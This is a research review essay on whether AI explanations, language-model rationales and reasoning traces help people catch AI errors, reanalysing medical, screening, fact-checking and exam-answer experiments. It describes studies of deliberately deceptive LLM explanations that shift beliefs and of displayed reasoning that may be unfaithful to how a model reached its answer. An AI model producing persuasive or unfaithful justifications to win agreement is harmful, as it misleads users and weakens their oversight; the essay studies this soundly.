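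Highlighted features and heat maps are fairly weak attempts at persuasion, and a written rationale might be more persuasive. Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues, including Tschandl, Daneshjou and Ghassemi, tested several kinds of explanation, some written by language models, with 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin diseases from images. According to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), wrong AI advice did not mislead the physicians, and they performed best when they saw only the model's prediction. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department at Columbia (DBMI), is more cautious, reporting that persuasive explanations have much less influence on people with clinical training, but still some. If the physicians did best without explanations, the explanations may have worsened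 their performance, perhaps by distracting them or making them doubt good advice, even if they did not lead them into the AI's errors.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, clinicians who saw explanations followed wrong advice more often.

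The review's references show that two of the three studies in which explanations made wrong advice more harmful are also among the five in which explanations improved overall performance. This would happen if explanations led participants to agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

There is little clinical evidence that explanations make experts more likely to follow wrong advice. The larger and better-controlled experiments mostly found no clear effect, and only Jabbour's is precise enough to rule out a large one. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies from real clinical settings. The others were surveys or simulations, in which no patients were at risk.

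### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

The most detailed evidence that written explanations can make experienced people more compliant comes from outside medicine. MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose and first screens out proposals that fall below a minimum standard. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment conducted in one of these screenings. The 228 screeners, 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community, assessed 48 real proposals on health equity. GPT-4 recommended whether each proposal should pass or fail and gave criteria for failure.

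Screeners made some decisions with no AI, some with only the AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative. Each screener worked under two of these conditions, chosen at random, on a random selection of proposals. They made 3,002 decisions in all, about 13 per person. The rationales were plausible text rather than a record of how GPT-4 had reached its answer. The researchers wanted to know whether such text would sway people even if it had little basis.

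Screeners who saw AI advice, with or without a narrative rationale, were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who worked alone. When GPT-4 advised failing a proposal on subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale made little difference when the criteria were objective, meaning matters of fact that a screener could look up.

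In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that people with AI advice were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it advised rejection. They attribute this to how persuasive the narratives were and how consistently the criteria within them supported the same conclusion.

The newest version is a 2026 revision, which *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) lists under the original's working-paper number. A trade-press article, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), quotes the revision's main finding about mistakes: "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A productive override occurs when a screener recognises a flawed recommendation and rightly goes against it. Suppose GPT-4 advises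 failing a promising project because its plan looks vague. A screener who sees only the verdict has to open the application to find out why, and may discover that the plan is sound. If GPT-4 also supplies a fluent paragraph about the vague plan, the screener already has a reason to reject the project and may not check the application.

Narratives had their greatest effect on advice to reject, some of which was wrong. According to Wright, they substantially increased false negatives, meaning proposals that a screener rejected but an independent expert panel thought should advance. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the same version, adds that narratives reduced the opposite error of passing proposals that the panel would have rejected. It also reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 roughly 75% of the time with either kind of advice, compared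 with 54% among screeners who never saw its recommendation.

If those figures are right, narratives mainly made screeners more willing to reject proposals, without making them much more agreeable overall. The researchers connect this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, and to the fact that rejection is easy to justify when information is scarce. At this stage of a competition, a weak proposal that passes still faces another round of judging, while a good one that a screener rejects is eliminated.

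### Three versions of the result on quality

The three versions differ on whether the advice improved decisions. The abstract of the 2024 paper reports how people used the advice but not whether they decided better, and the paper stresses that creative work often has no correct answer. Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of that version, *The Future of Decision-Making*, nevertheless described the narratives as particularly effective because screeners followed them more. That treats compliance as the goal, but compliance is a benefit only if the advice is good.

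By 2025, Lane and colleagues had measured decision quality and reported that people with either kind of AI advice made better decisions than people without it, but that narratives were no improvement on the bare recommendation. In the 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, the bare recommendation improved decisions and the narratives did not, even though they led to more compliance.

In both later versions, screeners did no better with explained advice than with bare advice. The versions differ on whether explained advice still beat no advice at all. The newer result does not by itself show that narratives led to worse decisions than bare recommendations did, because one group can improve significantly on a baseline while another does not, even when the two groups hardly differ from each other.

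Four human experts supplied the benchmark for quality, so a "wrong" recommendation is one they disagreed with. The experiment produced about 3,000 decisions, but they all concern the same 48 proposals. The findings on wrong advice come from the much smaller number of proposals that GPT-4 misjudged, much as Bansal's findings came from eight reviews. Narratives may also lead people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential, though the 2025 abstract presents this only as suggestive.

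### What expertise changes

In the 2024 analysis, the AI advice and the narratives affected experts and community screeners alike. This may be weaker evidence about expertise than it seems, because Lane's group counted MIT Solve's employees, financial sponsors and reviewers as experts. They know the competition well, but a sponsor does not necessarily know more about health projects than an outsider, and so may be no better at noticing when GPT-4 has misjudged one.

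Clinical researchers usually define expertise by training or years in practice. Jackson's review includes ten studies of how expertise affects the use of advice. Five found that experts followed the AI less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Following the advice less often doesn't show that experts judged it better, but two studies looked at wrong advice in particular, and in both, experts were less likely to follow it.

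Dratsch's mammography results suggest that very experienced readers judged the AI's suggestions better, rather than being generally reluctant to follow them. They did at least as well as inexperienced readers when the AI was right, so they were not simply ignoring it, and they gave the right grade more than twice as often when it was wrong. The groups were small, but this is what one would expect if experience gives readers an independent opinion strong enough to withstand a bad suggestion.

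In the dermatology study, the 623 lay participants were much more easily misled by explanations than the physicians were. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two groups did different tasks. The lay participants only had to decide whether a mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole, while the physicians had to name possible skin diseases without a list of options.

There is less evidence on whether experts respond differently to the explanation itself, and it is mixed. In the prescribing study, doctors' years of experience had essentially no relation to how closely they followed the AI's fluid suggestions. More experienced doctors stayed very slightly closer to its vasopressor suggestions, but the researchers do not consider this a real association. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was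 unsure of its answer, and another in which the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

Expertise can also make doctors reject good advice. Several of the intensive-care doctors complained that the features behind the AI's suggested doses made no physiological sense. That is sometimes a good reason to distrust a recommendation, but a model trained on thousands of patients may have found a real pattern that doctors do not recognise. Nagendran and colleagues doubt that an honest explanation of such a pattern would persuade doctors.

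## Do written explanations from language models have the same effect?

Highlighted words and heat maps are computed from the model that made the recommendation. They may describe that model badly, but nobody chooses which words are highlighted. A language model, by contrast, can write a plausible case for almost any answer. To produce material for an experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT justified both, in texts much like those it wrote when simply asked the question.

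A model's tone can also change with its instructions. It can put "I am sure" or "I am not sure" in front of the same answer, and neither phrase has to match how often the model is right. People usually take good reasons and a confident tone as signs that someone knows the answer, but these signs are less informative when a model can produce them on request.

Some readers also take a model's explanation as an account of how it reached its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them understood at least some of its responses this way, especially when it cited sources or went step by step. The explanations in the studies below are justifications produced after the answer, not records of how the model reached it.

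### Answers with and without reasons

Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with a preregistered design and analysis plan. The final sample was 308 US adults recruited online. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They received advice from Theta, a fictional AI system whose responses the experimenters had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta was right on four questions. Some responses gave only the answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and got no feedback.

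The experiment used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. When Theta gave answers without explanations, participants followed the wrong ones more often than the right ones, which is why discrimination is negative in the first row of the table. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

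| What Theta showed | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without links, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points (p = 0.002) and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. Kim and colleagues do not test the increase for wrong answers separately, and it could be due to chance. With links, an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points. Averaged over the comparisons with and without links, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 73.2% to 79.9%, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

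The explanations lowered the criterion by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with or without links, which means people became more willing to accept recommendations. Discrimination rose slightly in one comparison and fell slightly in the other, and both changes are small enough to be chance, so there is no clear sign that people became better at judging which recommendations to accept.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. Explained answers scored 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it gave one.

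Part of the effect may come from how odd answers without explanations looked beside answers with them. Every participant saw both kinds, and 28 wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Someone who only ever receives answers without explanations might trust them more than these participants did.

### Links and contradictions

Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). They improved discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, by about half a standard deviation when there was no explanation and by about a quarter when there was one. The criterion, which reflects how readily people accept answers overall, hardly changed.

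However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people got 37% of the questions right if they clicked, compared with 24% if they had links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have clicked more often. Most of those who clicked still followed the wrong answer.

The links were also unusually good: all led to real pages, which tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search engines often gave sources that did not support their statements, and they suspect that bad links could do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is.

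In this experiment, adding an explanation to answers that already had links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong ones by 8.7, so accuracy fell. The same changes would have raised accuracy if the AI had been right more than about 57% of the time.

In Kim and colleagues' study, three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (p = 0.002).

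These contradictions arose unplanned in the answers to three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons. According to the paper's introduction, people also relied less on contradictory explanations than on wrong answers given without an explanation, which they followed about 73% of the time. That gap is only 3.5 points and could easily be due to chance. A more cautious reading is that contradictions cancelled the extra persuasion an explanation usually adds.

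### Reading the evidence instead

An earlier and much smaller experiment compared explanations with the evidence itself. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. Crowd workers had written the claims to fool other crowd workers who had to check them. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs that a search tool found. A third saw ChatGPT's verdicts, which were right about 78% of the claims, with short explanations based on the same paragraphs. A fourth saw an explanation for each side of the claim but no overall verdict. The fifth saw the verdict, the explanation and the paragraphs.

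The table shows how often people judged a claim correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Verdict, explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with paragraphs (73%), and explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict.

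People shown arguments for both sides agreed less often with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts than people shown one side, but also less often with its right ones. On the published averages, discrimination was almost the same with one-sided and two-sided texts, at about 0.74 and 0.76. For the two-sided group, this figure compares people's judgements with a verdict they had not seen. The groups differed more in their tendency to side with ChatGPT's verdict. Because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time, siding with it less often lowered accuracy by about six points. Two-sided texts would have led to higher accuracy only with a model that was right on fewer than 60% of the claims. Each group had just 16 people, so all these figures are rough.

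ChatGPT could make both sides convincing, which is partly why the two-sided texts did not help people judge better. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time in wins. The opposing text correctly put him fifth, but the supporting text repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Sometimes ChatGPT failed to argue for the weaker side and gave the same answer twice, which was a useful clue.

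When people rejected a wrong explanation and answered correctly, 41% of the reasons they gave involved a contradiction in its text. In one case, ChatGPT labelled as false the claim that a man had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then wrote that both were true. People who also had the paragraphs mostly relied on them instead of the explanation. They took as long as people who saw only the paragraphs and were no more accurate overall.

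### How sure the reader becomes

A reader who finds no contradiction and opens no links has to judge the answer by how the text sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can do this. A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer. This probability, the model's confidence, is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally don't see it. Across two experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

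In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that readers could not get from the explanations.

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. This overestimate is less damning because readers could not have known how hard the questions were for the models. Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the questions and PaLM 2 on 50%.

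In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models how sure to sound and how much to write. Each answer came in nine versions, which combined one of three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the model.

Readers were more confident when the model sounded surer, as one would hope. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer, they gave the right one the higher estimate 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The experimenters interpret this as moderate evidence of no real difference. These figures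 measure confidence rather than which answers people accepted, but the pattern matches Kim's.

Steyvers and colleagues also examined what would happen if a model's wording matched its calculated confidence, using only the ratings from the second experiment where the two matched, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, readers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They had followed the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer they were right in only a third of cases, so knowing that the model was unsure was of limited use to those who could not work out the answer themselves.

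### Does more persuasive wording work better?

If length and a confident tone make readers surer, openly persuasive language might have a larger effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 320 participants, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read short profiles, and half judged whether a student would pass a class while the other half judged whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. GPT-4o made a prediction for each profile and was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time.

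In each half, one group saw only the prediction. Three other groups also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, written in a neutral style, "a persuasive style", or "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The explanations were similar in length and supported the same predictions. For one student, the neutral version listed good signs, including few absences and no failed classes. The propaganda version used much the same facts and described any doubt as "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential". The words appeared one at a time, as in a chatbot. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

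Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive wording would make people follow the AI more often and lower their accuracy, but neither prediction held. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03). The increase was borderline for the mildly persuasive version (p just under 0.09), and reliance dropped back for the propaganda version. Readers may have noticed the manipulation and resisted it. They also took much longer to decide after reading these texts.

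Marusich and colleagues report no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation, so the results do not establish that propaganda persuades less than neutral prose. The extreme version also contained exaggeration and deliberately bad arguments, so it may simply have been a worse explanation. Still, a plain list of reasons was enough to make people follow the AI more often.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). But if the explanations' only effect had been to make people agree five percentage points more often with an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy would have risen by two points. With 80 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed an increase that small.

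Marusich and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people relied on the predictions more, but much of the increase seemed to come from wrong predictions, so the difference shrank. This would be the clearest sign so far that written explanations make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, instead of just more agreeable. But the analysis was not part of the registered plan, and the paper reports no significance test for it. Kim's experiment does not show the same loss.

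### Explanations written to deceive

In the studies so far, wrong explanations represented unintentional errors. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations that deliberately argue for a falsehood. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, they saw an AI verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only the verdict, and the others also read an explanation.

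Wrong verdicts with an explanation increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones, compared with the same verdicts alone. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. This difference may be partly due to what people already believed, since someone who already thinks a false headline is false can't change their belief much when an honest explanation agrees. Neither scoring well on a test of careful thinking nor having little trust in AI reliably protected people.

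Explanations were less convincing when they were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if every statement in them were true. This helps careful readers somewhat, but it does not protect them against a valid argument that starts from a false statement.

The longer preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), describes how the team made the explanations. They gave GPT-3 a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". For each headline they generated five honest and five deceptive explanations, ranked them automatically for relevance and lack of repetition, and kept the best. They then checked the facts and logic by hand.

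The preprint also covers a second group of participants, who judged trivia. One of the preprint's examples treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so if the experiment used the same label, participants who believed the "deceptive" explanation were right. The conference paper reports only the headline results.

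Kim's experimenters obtained wrong explanations in a similar way, by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend. In deception, unlike an honest mistake, someone knows the answer is false and wants the reader to believe it. That person can choose the falsehood, generate many explanations and publish the most convincing one. When a model makes a mistake in ordinary use, the reader gets whatever explanation it writes, including any contradictions. Models also tend to make mistakes on questions where their calculated confidence is low, so a system could in principle warn the reader, though a deceiver can leave out the warning. Danry's results are therefore better evidence of what a propagandist could achieve than of how often readers accept ordinary mistakes.

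### What newer models might change

All these results come from older models. Danry's team used GPT-3, and Si's used the version of GPT-3.5 available in the summer of 2023. Kim's texts date from the summer of 2024. Even Marusich's paper, which appeared in May 2026, used explanations that GPT-4o wrote in March 2025.

Marusich and colleagues gave the same instructions to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and used software to score the texts for emotional tone and persuasiveness. The three styles differed in much the same way for all the models, so the researchers do not expect people to respond very differently to the newer models' texts. They did not show these texts to any participants.

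An explanation's style may matter less than whether it contradicts itself when the answer is wrong. In both Kim's and Si's experiments, people caught wrong answers partly because the explanations contradicted themselves. If newer models do this less often when they are wrong, readers will lose one of the few clues that worked. Newer models may also be wrong less often, in which case people could become more accurate overall while accepting a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

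## Does showing a model's reasoning help people catch its errors?

Some language models now produce reasoning traces, in which they try out steps and sometimes correct themselves. A user who could read a trace might find the mistake behind a wrong answer, just as a maths teacher can often see from a pupil's working where the pupil went wrong. This is harder with a justification that the model writes after the answer is fixed.

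What appears on the screen as "reasoning" can be any of three texts:

- A raw trace is everything the model wrote before its answer, including false starts.
- A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace, which another model may write.
- A post-hoc explanation is a case for the answer that a model writes afterwards, with or without access to the trace.

Even a model's raw reasoning trace may not be faithful to what produced its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what look like summaries, while DeepSeek R1 shows its raw trace. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models show a commentary for the reader that differs from the trace, and Palod and colleagues suspect that the models may write it after the answer.

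The paper prints several versions of the reasoning for one calculus problem, and the differences matter to anyone looking for a mistake. In the raw trace, R1 applies a rule, checks whether the rule always holds, derives it again, and ends by discussing how to format the letter A. The summary keeps the main argument, but at the hardest step it gives only the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations, we find" and the result, so a reader couldn't see a slip in those calculations. The post-hoc explanation is a tidy derivation with no sign of doubt.

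### Hard exam questions with no way to check

Palod and colleagues studied how these texts affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They took physics, chemistry and maths problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and recruited high-school graduates online, who would know the vocabulary but could rarely solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers expected a session to last about 20 minutes, which leaves little time to check a long trace line by line.

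Each of the five groups was meant to have 25 people, but the published figures imply that two had only 24. One group saw just the problem and the answer. A second also saw R1's raw trace, and a third saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of it. A fourth saw a post-hoc argument for the answer by another model, DeepSeek V3, which was told to explain why the answer was correct even when it wasn't. The fifth saw V3's arguments both for and against the answer.

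In the table below, discrimination (d') and the criterion follow from the published acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Post-hoc case | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
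| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer. They also accepted 54% of wrong answers, which is a poor result but almost exactly the same share as people accepted without the trace. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether the answer is right or wrong, but their figures for traces don't show this.

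Readers of the trace did become more willing to accept answers, as the lower criterion shows. If that had been the only change, they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. They actually accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, which suggests that the trace also gave them some information. The post-hoc case fits the paper's description a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by 3.8 points, but acceptance of right answers rose by 13.6 points.

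The paper also claims that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Comparing this share across groups is fair here because the AI was right half the time in every group, though it can mislead when one AI is right more often than another. But false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with post-hoc explanations and 41.9% with traces. Palod and colleagues acknowledge the high baseline in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge, but they do not change the claim.

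They also describe two-sided explanations as the only kind that helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. But the summary also did both, by smaller amounts. Overall, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well with the two-sided explanation and the raw trace.

### How much can 25 people per group show?

Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Even if every judgement were independent, the difference in acceptance of wrong answers between the trace and the answer alone would have a margin of about 14 points either way. Showing a trace could therefore substantially raise acceptance of wrong answers, as the authors believe, or substantially lower it. The gain in d' of 0.42 is also uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made eight judgements,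 four of them on problems that everyone saw.

The significance tests in the paper's appendix all compare the other groups with the two-sided group. None compares a trace, a summary or a post-hoc case with the answer alone, which is the comparison needed to support the main claim.

Two of the appendix's 12 tests on people's judgements are significant, but neither would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. People who saw only the answer judged less accurately than the two-sided group (p = 0.032), and people who saw the post-hoc case were more likely than the two-sided group to accept wrong answers (p = 0.017). In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the two-sided group was 7.3 points more accurate than the answer-only group, with an interval from 2.6 points less accurate to 17 points more accurate. The trace and two-sided groups did not differ significantly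 in accuracy (p = 0.93) or in acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14).

The experiment gives some evidence that two-sided explanations are better than one-sided ones, and almost none that raw traces make people worse at judging answers. The results for problems that participants said they could not solve are consistent with this. On those problems, participants were right 46.7% of the time with the answer alone, 58.9% with the trace and 56.7% with the two-sided explanation.

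### Would two-sided explanations be better in practice?

People who saw two-sided explanations accepted both right and wrong answers about seven percentage points less often than people who saw traces. If the AI is right half the time, these differences cancel out, leaving people's overall accuracy about the same. If it is right 80% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give an accuracy of 69% with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations. Traces would then be better, unless accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

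The arguments against an answer can also have little substance. In the calculus example, R1's answer was right, so V3 listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting to divide by two. Such doubts apply to almost any calculation and may simply make readers warier, which would explain why people accepted both right and wrong answers less often than with the one-sided case. Discrimination was only slightly higher with the two-sided case, at 0.54 compared with 0.44, and in Si's earlier experiment with factual claims it hardly differed between one-sided and two-sided texts.

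Arguments for and against an answer can also influence people on questions they could judge without help. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings for 200 answers to commonsense questions. The ratings shifted when people read a model's arguments for an answer, against it, or both.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a larger gain. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The researchers take this as evidence that the reasoning improved people's decisions and understanding, but if the model was usually right, people could have gained as much just by agreeing with it more often.

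### When readers find a trace helpful

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. Participants said yes most often for post-hoc cases (83.0%), which a different model had written after R1 answered. They said yes for 72.4% of two-sided explanations, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of raw traces. The two-sided explanations differed significantly from each of the other three.

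People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. Readers can calculate how many of these answers were right from the published percentages.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, rated helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace, rated unhelpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
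| Two-sided explanation, rated helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Two-sided explanation, rated unhelpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

People who felt that a reasoning trace had helped them understand accepted the answer almost regardless of whether it was right. Overall, people shown traces told right answers from wrong ones mostly when they found the trace unhelpful. By contrast, people shown two-sided explanations could tell the difference only when they found the explanation helpful.

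One possible reason is that traces behind wrong answers are more muddled, so readers who get lost are right to become suspicious. People did find traces helpful somewhat less often when the answer was wrong. But they rated the traces after deciding whether to accept the answer, and may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. The numbers are also small.

If confusion does work as a warning, a clearer presentation could remove that warning. The summaries were easier to read than the traces, and estimated discrimination was lower with them (0.39 compared with 0.57), though the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also have arisen because the summaries left out steps that some readers could check.

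### Flaws planted in moral reasoning

Few of Palod's participants could have found an error in the physics. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, instead used reasoning that almost anyone could follow. They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The verdict matched the label in a published collection of moral scenarios half the time and contradicted it otherwise. "Right" here means in agreement with the people who labelled the scenarios.

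GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning, and two people checked that it had no flaws. In most cases the researchers then planted one of three flaws. They removed an important step (an omission), rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one (a contradiction), or added a detail that was not in the picture or the description (an invention). Participants judged whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and the table shows how often they said it did.

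| Flaw in the reasoning | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% | 66.3% |

People noticed most contradictions and invented objects but missed six in ten omissions. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented object on the page, but they can notice a missing step only if they know it should be there. Some omissions may also have seemed harmless, because people often leave out obvious steps.

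Omissions were also the most common flaw GPT-5.2 found when the researchers had it inspect reasoning from six models that contained no planted errors. Like people, models asked to find the planted flaws caught fewer omissions (30% to 68%) than contradictions (70% to 94%). When the researchers told a model to look specifically for missing steps, it found 90% of the omissions but also reported errors in half of the flawless cases.

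A wrong verdict made people more likely to report an error, whether or not the researchers had planted one. For each type of flaw, the gap between flawed and flawless reasoning was similar for right and wrong verdicts. This suggests that people who saw a verdict they disliked became more willing to say that something was wrong, without getting much better at finding it. (Some of the 27% who reported an error in flawless reasoning may have had a point, since reasoning that reaches the wrong verdict has arguably gone wrong somewhere.)

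### Agreement, trust and tone

Park and colleagues also asked participants how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers conclude that people often base their trust on whether they agree with the verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning.

A high correlation is unsurprising when the same person gives both ratings, one after the other. The word "regardless" is also too strong. When the verdict was right, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 with flawless reasoning, 3.72 with an omission, and just over 3 with a contradiction or an invention. Agreement with right verdicts also fell, from 5.86 to 4.62, when the reasoning contradicted itself. Participants evidently cared about flaws they noticed. As one would expect, those who missed a planted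 flaw gave about the same ratings as people who had read flawless reasoning.

Bad reasoning made people less willing to agree with right verdicts but had little effect on agreement with wrong ones, which was already low. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether displaying it makes people accept verdicts more often.

The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. Some participants read the original text, some read a confident version with phrases such as "it is evident that", and others read a cautious version with words such as "perhaps". Participants reported an error in 40.5% of cases with the confident version, 47.0% with the original and 50.4% with the cautious version. Agreement and trust did not change significantly.

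Park and colleagues take this as evidence that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but part of the drop could be a fall in false alarms. The tone figures seem to include flawless reasoning, because they average about 46%, close to the 48% average across all four rows of the table and well below the 58% for the three kinds of flawed reasoning. The effect was largest for omissions, so people probably also missed some real flaws because of the confident wording.

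### Does the layout of the reasoning matter?

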